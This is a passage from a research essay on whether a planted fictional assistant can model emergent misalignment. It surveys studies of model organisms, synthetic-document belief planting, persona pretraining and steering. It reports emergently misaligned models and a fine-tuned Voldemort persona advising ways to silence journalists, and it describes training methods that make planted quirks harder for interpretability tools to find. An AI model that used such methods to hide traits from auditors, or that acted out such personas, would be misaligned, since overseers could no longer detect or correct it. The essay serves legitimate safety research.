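The circle arises for planted characters too, but for an unusual reason. Researchers can fine-tune a model on insecure code and question it for as long as they like, but they can't directly observe why it became malicious. To show that Dorvik is a good model of that change, they would need evidence that persona selection also occurs in the insecure-code model, which is the claim about ordinary cases they hoped to use Dorvik to support.

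Comparative process tracing suggests a way forward. On the persona account, fine-tuning first changes how the model represents the Assistant, and this change then affects its answers on other subjects. Researchers could look for that change in representation in the Dorvik model, where they know which character to look for, and then look for a similar change in the insecure-code model. The second search would provide most of the evidence for the ordinary-case claim. The planted character would help researchers decide what to search for, which is close to what LaFollette and Shanks mean by a hypothetical analogical model.

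### Three kinds of validity

This problem is particularly hard in psychiatry because researchers disagree about what causes the disorders they want to model. Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, assessed 18 models by three standards that researchers still use.

Predictive validity is the success of predictions made from the model. For depression, Willner asked whether tests with a model identify effective antidepressants of different types, avoid false positives and false negatives, and rank drugs by strength in roughly the order doctors would. Face validity is resemblance to the disorder. The model should share several features specific to depression and show none that patients lack. Construct validity concerns the theoretical rationale. The animal's behaviour and the feature of depression it represents should both have clear interpretations, the two should be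 homologous, and the feature should have an established relation to depression.

Five of the 18 models could be judged only on their predictions, and only six were candidates for all three kinds of validity. One of the models that failed was based on the fact that most antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine in animals, including its tendency to make them press a lever more often for rewarding brain stimulation, which looked relevant to depression. The model's predictions were right for many antidepressants, but the drugs seem to produce this effect by slowing the liver's breakdown of amphetamine, so that more of it reaches the brain, and not by acting on mood.

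**Predictive validity** is the easiest of the three to test for planted characters. Experimenters could test several changes to training, such as a lower learning rate, fewer examples or updating only the later layers, and measure how much each one reduces Dorvik's shift towards trains and how much it reduces emergent misalignment. If the changes ranked in the same order for both effects, planted characters would be useful for predicting side effects. But the amphetamine case shows that such agreement would not establish a common cause, and a change that weakens all learning would reduce both effects anyway.

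Dorvik has moderate **face validity**. As in emergent misalignment, the model learns one thing and changes in another, apparently unrelated way. But emergent misalignment affects many kinds of answer at once, whereas the basic Dorvik experiment tests one preference. The Dorvik model also has detailed knowledge of a fictional assistant from thousands of recent documents, which the insecure-code model lacks.

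The comparison is weakest on construct validity. Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret either a Dorvik success, which latent-state matching can still explain, or emergent misalignment. The two also may not have the same cause. Willner rejected similarity of cause as a criterion for models of depression because the causes of depression were themselves under investigation, as the causes of emergent misalignment are now.

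### The case for AI model organisms

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed a research programme at Anthropic to build AI model organisms. They were worried about models that behave well in training but pursue other aims once in use. At the time there was almost no strong evidence about such failures, and a model that deceived people well would be hard to catch. They therefore suggested producing the failure deliberately and studying it in models known to have it.

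Hubinger and colleagues describe four levels of realism. At the lowest, a model can show the behaviour if someone explicitly trains or prompts it to. At the second, the behaviour emerges in a setup that makes it especially likely. At the third, it emerges in training similar to what developers normally use. At the fourth, it emerges even though the developers tried to prevent it. They recommend starting with what they call maximal spoonfeeding and gradually reducing it. They say model organisms at the lowest level are merely existence proofs, while those at the highest provide evidence about how likely the behaviour is.

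The organisms have several uses, and these need different kinds of support.

| Use of a model organism | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Refuting the view that no model could have the property | A possibility claim |
| Showing that a safety technique can miss or fail to remove the property | A possibility claim, since one failure is enough |
| Showing that a technique works on real cases | Real cases must resemble the organism in whatever ways affect the technique |
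| Learning what causes the property | The same causes must operate in ordinary training |
| Estimating how likely the property is | The training must be close to what developers do |

Hubinger and colleagues hoped for all of these. For example, they wrote that if a standard training method removed deceptive behaviour from every organism, that would be evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice. This inference requires much more than showing that deceptive behaviour is possible, because the organisms might all be fragile in a way that naturally deceptive models are not. In the online discussion of *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader doubted that organisms at the early stages are particularly strong evidence of what will happen in practice, but thought that those at the later stages would be reasonable evidence.

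Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves. The mechanism that produces misalignment in a model organism may differ from the one that produces it in practice, so a remedy that works on the organism may not work elsewhere. They propose producing the same behaviour in many different ways and looking for conclusions that hold across all of them. Later researchers have followed this sensible advice for one type of conclusion, with discouraging results.

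The Dorvik experiment is at the second of the four levels. The experimenters don't train the Assistant to recommend trains, but they prepare the model so that training on verse will probably make the Assistant recommend them. If the planted-case claim is true, a successful experiment is enough for the first use in the table. Explaining the side effects of a developer's fine-tuning is listed further down.

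### The same model with a different history

AI researchers have a big advantage over biologists in one respect, because the planted model and its target can have the same architecture and even start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, researchers can copy a model, plant Dorvik in one copy and fine-tune the other on insecure code. Biologists who study a disease in rats have to apply their results to patients of a different species.

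They can also check whether the planting changed anything important by fine-tuning the Dorvik copy on insecure code as well. It should become malicious about as often as the untouched copy. A large difference would mean that the documents had altered how the model generalises, making the two copies less comparable than their shared origin suggests.

The planted model differs from its target mainly in where the character came from. Belzung and Lemoine's *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* refines Willner's standards and separates pathogenic validity, which concerns how a condition arises, from mechanistic validity. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For instance, a mouse with a surgically damaged pancreas may be useful for studying the effects of low insulin, but it can't show why people develop diabetes.

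The origin of a property matters fairly little for many uses of AI model organisms. A researcher testing whether a monitoring tool can miss a hidden goal may not care how the goal got there. But the persona account is a claim about origins. On this account, the insecure-code model is malicious because it learned in pretraining about characters who write such code and are also malicious. This explanation requires both that pretraining produced a suitable character and that the model uses it. Because the Dorvik experiment supplies the character, it can test only the second condition, whether a model uses a character it has.

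### The model organism lottery

The method of planting a behaviour may matter even when the behaviour's origin doesn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to give models the same quirks, then compared how easily interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, could find those quirks.

They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b-it, which have about a billion parameters each. Some of the trained models believed eight false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian dishes when food came up, and some mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military. The team used seven training methods. Six of them added the quirk to a finished chat model, using sample conversations, synthetic documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with or without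 an equal amount of unrelated data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the preference pairs to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers published its training data, so the team could repeat the DPO stage of its original post-training with the quirk worked into some of the data. Including extra versions and repeat runs, the team trained 61 models.

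A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to diagnose for that reason alone. To control for this, the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. On the final test, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The quirks appeared on only 0.14% of unrelated prompts on average.

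The team then applied four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Activation steering exaggerates the average internal difference between the quirky model and the original, to test whether the quirk appears in the text. The logit lens translates internal activity at an intermediate layer into the words it makes more likely, and the Jacobian lens does the same while correcting for changes between layers.

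The readings varied widely between models that behaved alike. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison, though the logit lens results differed for Italian food. No other training method was consistently easy or hard to read, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the underlying model. Writing new training data for the submarine quirk generally made the quirk harder to find, even when the training method and the quirk's frequency stayed the same. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference in the cake models, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the results.

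The team trained another 96 models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The two models in each pair always had different architectures, because traits are known to pass between closely related models through hidden signals.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk correctly identified with activation oracles |
| --- | --- |
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
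| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on sample conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Distilled models were therefore about two and a half times harder to read than directly trained ones, although the team had tried to match how often the two models in each pair showed the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that data written to plant a quirk is odd in style and leaves a trace that the tools detect. A distilled model learns from the first model's ordinary-sounding answers, so it may never acquire the trace.

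Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make planted behaviour less conspicuous, did not work reliably. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on the OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

When Szablewski and colleagues varied the training method, most conclusions about which models are easy to interpret did not hold. These results are a serious problem for the plan to look for conclusions that hold across many kinds of model organism. However, the models were small and had harmless quirks, and larger models may behave differently.

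### What counts as a good organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that part of the trouble is that researchers usually check only whether an organism shows the intended behaviour. They propose three criteria:

- **The behaviour is installed.** The model shows it when the trigger is present and not when the trigger is absent.
- **The model keeps its general abilities.** It should know about as much as the original model and converse about as well.
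- **Its outputs are natural.** A judge shouldn't be able to tell its written reasoning from the original's, and its internal activity on unrelated text shouldn't give the behaviour away.

Two of the cake models from the Lottery show why the first criterion isn't enough. Both showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues found similar damage in Pando, another published set of organisms, which follow a hidden rule when deciding things like whether to buy a car. The original training had taught these models to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision.

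Wang and colleagues compared training methods on a new set of model organisms built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a bias in answering medical questions, such as favouring low doses for Asian patients. DPO preserved more of the original model than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the desired answers directly. The difference was largest for medical knowledge. Mixing in general chat data made the organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up habits from that data. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

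The best results came from merging, which moves the trained model part of the way back to the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The value of q ranges from 0 for the original model to 1 for the fully trained one. In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to count as installed. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 matches the original model.

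These better-preserved models were harder to read in some cases and easier in others. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In their medical models, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens worked better on models with a racial bias if they had kept more medical knowledge (0.49), but worse on models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40).

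This complicates the impression from integrated DPO that realistic organisms are harder to read. An organism can be realistic because its training resembles a developer's or because the finished model resembles an undamaged one, and these two kinds of realism may affect a tool differently. Wang and colleagues also found only a correlation, which does not show that preserving a model's abilities changes how readable it is. They warn that someone could optimise for their measures without making the organism more realistic.

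### What equal behaviour can hide

Neither paper tests persona selection. The planted behaviours are individual quirks and biases, with no held-out trait, and the main question is how easily a tool can detect them. But the results show that models can display a behaviour equally often while differing greatly internally. A count of train recommendations alone therefore can't establish that persona selection produced them.

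Two models can differ in readability without differing in mechanism. A tool may be detecting a trace of oddly written training data that plays no part in producing the behaviour. For example, two cake models could recommend the wrong oven temperature by the same mechanism, even if only one of them carries the trace.

Behavioural evidence is still useful despite these results. The Lottery models were equal on one measure, but a second measure can reveal a difference, as the model that repeated itself shows. The scattered-traits control uses the same principle to distinguish persona selection from plain association. It can't distinguish persona selection from latent-state matching, because both predict the same travel advice.

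An obvious response is to look inside the models, as comparative process tracing requires, but the Lottery results give reason for caution here too. Experimenters usually plant characters with synthetic documents, and Wang and colleagues found that this method left detectable traces in the internal activity of the cake models. A tool could easily find Dorvik in the planted model and no corresponding character in the insecure-code model just because the two models were trained differently. Failing to find a character in the insecure-code model would therefore be weak evidence against the ordinary-case claim.

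A positive result in both models would be more informative, because a trace left by the Dorvik documents can't explain a finding in a model that never saw them. Researchers would still need to show that what they found affects the model's answers. Unlike many auditors, researchers studying a side effect of fine-tuning can usually keep a copy of the model from before the training. This is an advantage because the tools in the Lottery generally worked best when used to compare a quirky model with the original.

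### Making planted characters more realistic

A defender of planted characters can reply that these are problems with crude model organisms, and that experimenters can build better ones. They could use DPO for the rhyme training, merge the trained model partway back towards the original, and check that the merged model still converses normally. They could also spread the Dorvik material thinly through ordinary training data and use no more rhymed examples than a developer might use.

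These changes would fix several problems. If the model keeps its abilities, general damage can't explain a change in its travel advice. If Dorvik leaves fewer conspicuous traces, a tool that finds him is more likely to find an ordinary character too. If the effect still appears at a realistic dose, persona selection becomes a more plausible explanation for the effects of a developer's fine-tuning. Experimenters would have to repeat the manipulation check after merging, since merging could weaken the character as well as reduce the damage.

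Even if better training methods produced a perfectly fluent Dorvik model with no detectable traces, the model would still have learned about Dorvik from documents the experimenters wrote. Planting Dorvik during pretraining would bring his origin closer to that of an ordinary character, although the experimenters would still have chosen his traits. If they left the traits to chance as well, the model would be as realistic as possible, but nobody would know which traits to test.

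## Whether a planted character can stand in for one learned in pretraining

Suppose a well-controlled Dorvik experiment shows that persona selection caused the shift towards trains. Using that result to explain why a model became malicious after training on insecure code requires the bridging premise, which is that a language model stores and retrieves a planted character in the same way as the personas it learned from pretraining text. If this premise is false, the result applies only to planted characters.

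A model might store Dorvik as thoroughly as it stores Sherlock Holmes, yet play him only when a conversation closely resembles the documents about him. Or it might store little about him beyond verse and trains, yet start playing him at the first couplet because it was trained on those documents recently.

Researchers can't compare Dorvik with the character behind emergent misalignment because, as the extrapolator's circle implies, they don't yet know whether such a character exists. But they can list the ways planted characters usually differ from those learned in pretraining and vary those differences one at a time.

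| Difference | Dorvik | A character learned in pretraining | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number and variety of texts | Thousands of documents from one generator | Anything from a few texts to millions, by many writers | Vary the number of documents and of prompts for generating them |
| Timing | After most or all of pretraining | Throughout pretraining | Insert the same documents early or late |
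| Dilution | Perhaps half of the data at that stage | A tiny part of the data | Mix in more ordinary text |
| Competing characters | Few others with the same odd habits | Many others who share each trait | Plant several rhyming assistants with different travel preferences |
| Depth of learning | Unknown until tested | Varies with the character | Test indirect uses, resistance to challenge and internal activity |

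Some of these differences probably make a planted character easier to select, and others make it harder. The Dorvik documents agree with one another and come late in training, which should help, but there are far fewer of them than texts about pirates. Scarcity doesn't always prevent an effect, since the Assistant in *Story Imprinting* picked up a habit that fewer than 2% of the stories showed. If planted characters are harder to select overall, a success with Dorvik suggests that a model could select a familiar villain at least as easily, but if they are easier, the success is much weaker evidence for that.

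### How deeply a model believes a planted fact

Researchers have studied depth of learning most closely, but mainly for facts. Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways. The first, generality, is whether the model uses a planted fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, such as the bakery budget. The second, robustness, is whether the model keeps to the fact when it reflects or when someone argues against it. The third is whether the model's internal activity on a statement of the fact resembles its activity on true statements.

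The team compared three ways of planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: prompting, mechanistic editing, and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, the team used the best of 20 persuasive system prompts that Claude wrote for each fact. Mechanistic editing directly changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute, such as cake baking to 350°F.

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal activity |
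| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | High, except for egregious falsehoods | Low | Resembles true statements on a standard test |
| Mechanistic editing | Low | Low | Low resemblance |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for egregious falsehoods | High, except for some egregious falsehoods | Resembles true statements on a standard test, but a stricter test detects most planted falsehoods |

How well training on false documents worked depended heavily on how plausible the claims were. It worked well for invented events set after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and for conceivable events set before the data ended. It also worked for most subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The effect was fragile for egregious falsehoods. A model trained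 on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In the standard internal test, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. For the stricter test, the team planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included planted facts in the probe's training data. This probe picked out most planted falsehoods on topics it had not seen, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. The model may still believe a planted fact that the probe can detect, though. The probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing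 surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The model usually came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The variety of the documents, which mattered a lot for indirect uses of a fact, barely changed the model's direct answers. Clear statements of the fact and consistency between documents mattered much more than realism. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, unknown ones or none made little difference.

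Pretraining texts about ordinary characters often contradict one another, and many mention the character only in passing. Training on forty thousand consistent documents about Dorvik may well give a model more information about him than pretraining gives it about most minor characters.

### From facts to characters

Dorvik is like the invented recent events in that nothing in pretraining contradicts him, so a model can probably come to believe deeply that he prefers trains. But persona selection requires the Assistant to start preferring trains too. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and left open whether their results extend to interconnected beliefs or values, and a character involves both.

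Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied similar tests to characters. They gave the same Llama model 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and examined false claims that each would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an aether. In one condition, they fine-tuned the model on 300 questions and answers in character. Its answers to questions about things like its name and birthplace were then consistent with the persona 98.4% of the time, though it also had a system prompt describing the persona.

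A more intensive method, open character training, starts from a written description of the character. It trains the model to prefer answers that follow the description over the model's own out-of-character answers, and then trains it on introspective self-descriptions. For comparison, the team tested an emergently misaligned model on harmful falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

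| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" on a 0–1 scale | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim in a later question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift for emergent misalignment covers only claims about historical evil, while its two percentages also cover other kinds of claims, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. Still, a model that almost always answers as Darwin may drop one of Darwin's beliefs just because someone says many experts disagree.

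The small internal shift doesn't refute the persona account, because a model can simulate someone who believes in the aether without changing its own representation of what is true. It is a bigger problem for the bridging premise. If emergent misalignment changes that representation and planting a character doesn't, a planted character is a poor stand-in for emergent misalignment. However, Sturgeon and colleagues did not test synthetic documents, which might change the representation more than 300 sample answers do.

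Prompting also seems to work differently for facts and characters. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a false fact look true to a standard probe, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to be a historical figure had little effect on its representation of truth. The results may differ because telling a model that something is true is a different instruction from telling it to be someone who believes it. However, the two teams scored their probes differently, so the contrast is only suggestive.

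### A persona present from the start of pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) addresses the differences in timing and dilution by planting a persona during pretraining. The team wrote a constitution, a list of values with numbered articles, and had a language model use it to write short first-person reflections on web documents. A reflection on a harmful document, for example, might explain what was wrong and cite the relevant article. The team inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, preceded by a marker that would later open the Assistant's turns in chat.

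About a tenth of the documents received a reflection, but the reflections were short, so they made up only about 0.55% of the training text. Roughly half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of benign ones.

The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. At each size, one baseline was trained without reflections, and a second without reflections or the harmful documents. A third model received reflections throughout pretraining, a fourth only in the final stage, and a fifth in both. The third and fourth learned from exactly the same text, so comparing them is a good test of timing. All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the generator had written the answers to express the persona.

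An early report by Minder, Jiao and colleagues covered only the smaller models. In those models, reflections throughout pretraining reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to 1.7%. This was 63% below the unfiltered baseline and lower than the rate with late reflections. In the full paper, which used more kinds of attack, late reflections protected against jailbreaks at least as well as reflections throughout pretraining at both model sizes.

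Early reflections had a clearer advantage on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. At the larger size, the model with early reflections scored 19 percentage points higher on avoiding risky choices than the model with late ones. At the smaller size, the gap was about 4 points. The advantage of early reflections over the baseline without reflections also grew with model size, from about 2 points to 18. Someone who tested only the smaller models could easily have concluded that planting a persona early makes almost no difference to such choices.

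Minder and colleagues use the term persona binding for the process by which post-training attaches the Assistant to the persona from pretraining. If post-training attaches the Assistant to a neighbouring persona instead, the planted values don't carry over. The benefit on moral dilemmas depended on post-training answers that resembled the planted reflections, and it largely disappeared with the original answers to the same prompts. It is unclear exactly what has to match. In the early report, opening the Assistant's turns with a different marker removed the protection against jailbreaks, but in the full paper changing the marker had only a small effect.

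In a test similar to the Dorvik experiment, the team chose a constitution article, removed every post-training example that cited it, and checked whether the model still cited it when asked suitable questions. The model with early reflections cited the removed articles at 21% of its usual rate on average. It cited four of the five articles tested at least occasionally, and the fifth was very rare in pretraining. The baseline model never cited a removed article.

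This shows that something learned in pretraining can reappear in the Assistant without further training. But the baseline was never trained on the removed article, so it could not have cited it, whichever explanation is right. A better control would be trained on the same reflections, attributed to speakers other than the future Assistant. The model may also have learned only which article number tends to follow which subject after the marker. Minder and colleagues give a similar description alongside the persona account, saying that the reflections shape what the model predicts after the marker.

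The full paper goes too far in concluding that post-training can't install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. The team found that varying the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% had little effect on the model's responses to the dilemmas, but they tested only one form of supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

The training data could also support a more direct test, with facts that appeared only in pretraining as the held-out traits. About 10% of the reflections mention one of five facts about the persona's identity, such as its name or university, and three identity facts also appear in the post-training answers. Minder and colleagues abandoned this test, but the facts are still in the data they released.

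This design removes the difference in timing and much of the differences in variety and dilution. The persona also has to compete with every other character in the pretraining data. But unlike most characters, it always appears with a special marker that introduces it. The same generator also wrote both its reflections and the matching post-training answers. The smaller models trained on third-person reflections did about as well on questions about the constitution as the model with no reflections. This is a concern for Dorvik, whose documents would mostly describe him in the third person.

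The people who assembled the insecure code did not write it to match a particular villain's voice, yet the models trained on it became malicious. If a persona from pretraining was responsible, it was much easier to elicit than the one Minder and colleagues planted, which needed closely matched training data.

### Good and bad AIs in pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) planted descriptions of how AI systems behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web data, and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and acted either well or badly. Six language models generated these documents, which included news articles, research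 papers, lectures and film summaries.

Each test question described a situation an AI assistant might face, such as designing its own successor, and offered one acceptable and one harmful option for what it would do. The team had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety. It generated none for another 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

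| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most useful for the bridging premise because it concerns text that nobody planted. Filtering ordinary discussion of AI out of the pretraining data changed how the model played an AI assistant, and so did adding synthetic documents. This suggests that natural and planted descriptions can affect a model in the same general way, though it doesn't show that the model stores them in the same way. The filter also removed more than 9% of the data, so some of its effect may come from the loss of other material.

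Planted documents about well-behaved AIs also improved answers to the textbook questions, while those about badly behaved AIs made no difference there. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a simple version of the persona account would predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to target in post-training.

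Timing mattered less for Tice and colleagues than for Minder and colleagues. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout, which took about ten times as much synthetic text. The two results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents closely resembled the test questions, while Minder and colleagues' reflections did not target the moral dilemmas. Early exposure may help mainly when a model has to apply what it learned to unfamiliar situations. A held-out trait is a demanding test of this, so planting Dorvik late might make persona selection look weaker than it is. But neither project repeated its main training runs with several random seeds, so chance could account for part of the difference.

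Like the reflections, these documents were present throughout pretraining and formed a small part of it. They also came in more forms than the reflections and had to compete with all the other text about AI in the training data. But the team wrote them for the kind of decision it later tested, so the results provide little evidence about whether learning one trait leads a model to adopt another. The four models differed very little on tests of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion.

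### When the prediction fails

Suppose the Dorvik model learns to rhyme but recommends trains no more often than the controls. This result counts against persona selection only if the model had learned the character, which the manipulation check tests.

To see how much, suppose the persona account has a 50% chance of being true before the experiment. Suppose also that planting works 60% of the time, whether or not the account is true, and that the check always detects whether it worked. When planting works, the chance of a shift towards trains is 80% if the account is true and 20% if it is false. When planting doesn't work, the chance is 10% either way. These numbers are all invented.

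| Manipulation check | Probability of the persona account if no shift appears |
| --- | --- |
| Failed | 0.50 |
| Not done | 0.36 |
| Passed | 0.20 |

Planted facts usually needed at least 2,000 documents, so a model trained on 500 may fail the check because it cannot describe Dorvik at all. Its failure to recommend trains would then be uninformative, and experimenters should report the run as a failure of planting and try again.

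A failure is harder to interpret without a clear check that the model learned the character. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. These stories improved the model's choices much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. The researchers suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions. The first explanation implies that the model never properly learned the character, whereas the second allows that it learned the character but failed to use it. Asking the model about the companions could help decide between the two explanations.

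A model can pass a check for a planted character yet lack the trait the character is supposed to have. Berczi, Kim and colleagues found such cases with Personascope, a set of tests released in June 2026 that separately scores how fully a model adopts a persona and how far its values change. They made GPT-4.1 play Voldemort in four ways, and all four versions gave his name when asked who they were. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version based on examples in the prompt refused to help, while one fine-tuned version advised finding compromising material about the journalists.

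If the check was whether the model claimed to be Voldemort, and the held-out trait was his ruthlessness, the version that refused passed the check but didn't show the predicted trait. It is reasonable to object that safety training blocked Voldemort's ruthlessness, but the same objection doesn't work for Dorvik, because we wouldn't expect safety training to suppress a preference for trains.

A check can also be too easy to pass. Berczi and colleagues tested Thor, a persona that some emergently misaligned models had adopted spontaneously. Their model called itself Thor in all eight trials but refused all 40 harmful requests. It also mostly failed a stricter test of whether it spoke with Thor's voice and values. Critics and defenders could therefore disagree about whether the persona was in place, with critics citing the name and defenders citing the stricter test. Question wording also affects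 the results. The rate at which a Voldemort model justified its claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

The check for Dorvik should cover more than knowledge, because the ship-dispatch models behaved differently despite having about equal knowledge of their charter. Experimenters could first ask open questions about Dorvik, then tell the model to play him and see whether it recommends trains. To test whether the model associates verse with Dorvik, they could also show it a rhymed answer from an unnamed assistant and ask who probably wrote it. They should set a pass mark for each part in advance.

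A defender may still say that the model had learned a lot about Dorvik but assigned a very low probability to the Assistant resembling him. Under the earlier formula, a few training examples can overcome that low probability if the lesson is as distinctive as ending rhymed answers with the name of a colour. If assistants like Dorvik do this 90% of the time and ordinary verse-lovers do it 1% of the time, each example multiplies the odds in favour of Dorvik by 90. Even if he started out a million times less likely than an ordinary verse-lover, four examples would make him about 66 times as likely. Real fine-tuning may not follow the formula so closely, but defenders can say in advance how many examples they think would be needed.

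Without such commitments, experimenters can blame any failure on weak planting. They can always add documents or invent a stricter check, and then no result counts against persona selection. If they do adopt a stricter check after a failure, they should also apply it to their earlier successes. A model that recommends trains but fails the check probably recommends them for some reason other than having learned Dorvik's character.

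## Evidence that personas explain ordinary fine-tuning effects

Researchers can look for persona selection without planting a character. They can take a model that became malicious after training on insecure code, search its internal activity for signs of a persona, and interfere with whatever they find. This approach bears directly on the claim that personas explain ordinary fine-tuning effects, and it does not depend on whether Dorvik resembles the characters a model learned in pretraining.

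### What the claim requires

To show that fine-tuning on insecure code moved the Assistant towards a character the model had already learned, researchers have to find a pattern of internal activity that represents that character and then establish five things about it.

| Requirement | What would go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The representation exists before the fine-tuning | The fine-tuning may have built something new |
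| The fine-tuning moves it | The model may have the representation but not use it here |
| Blocking it removes the side effect | It may change alongside the side effect without contributing to it |
| Activating it in an untouched model produces the side effect | Other changes may do most of the work |
| Rival accounts predict something different | It may represent a topic, a tone or harmful content in general |

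The last requirement is needed because a pattern that represents harmful content, but no particular character, could pass every other test in the table. Such a pattern might exist before the training, grow stronger during it, and cause harmful answers whenever experimenters activate it.

### Characters nobody planted

The archaic bird names come from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on old names for birds but did not choose a character for it. The rest of the 19th-century character presumably came from pretraining. The model's answer that the United States has 38 states dates the speaker to roughly 1876 to 1889, when that was true.

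The sceptic's objection to Dorvik, that the experimenters wrote the two traits together, doesn't apply here. But nobody has a list of this character's traits, so the persona account doesn't predict whether the speaker would also be religious or know Latin. The century may also be a property of the text rather than the speaker, since books that use the old bird names also contain the old facts. Latent-state matching therefore predicts the answer "38 states" about as well as persona selection does.

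The insecure-code experiments have a better control, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on nearly the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Marks and colleagues cite a similar result from inoculation prompting, in which the user's message in each training example asks for insecure code. They argue that the request changes what the code implies about its author, since someone who inserts vulnerabilities unasked may be malicious, but someone who writes them on request is only following instructions.

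This is good evidence against any explanation in which the code itself causes the misalignment. It is weaker evidence against latent-state matching, because a model might learn to behave badly only in contexts like those of its training. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation prompting hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training context. A defender of the persona explanation could reply that the model uses the context to select which persona to enact. Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle that argument, which is one reason to look at the model's internal activity.

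### How steering works

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. One can treat that list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a common method. The model writes some answers as an evil character and others as a harmless one, and the researchers average its activity over each set and subtract:

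v = average activity (evil) − average activity (harmless)

The result is a persona vector. Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activity, h, while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α steers away from the trait. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Blocking, which researchers call projection, removes whatever part of the activity lies along the direction. If u is v scaled to length 1, then

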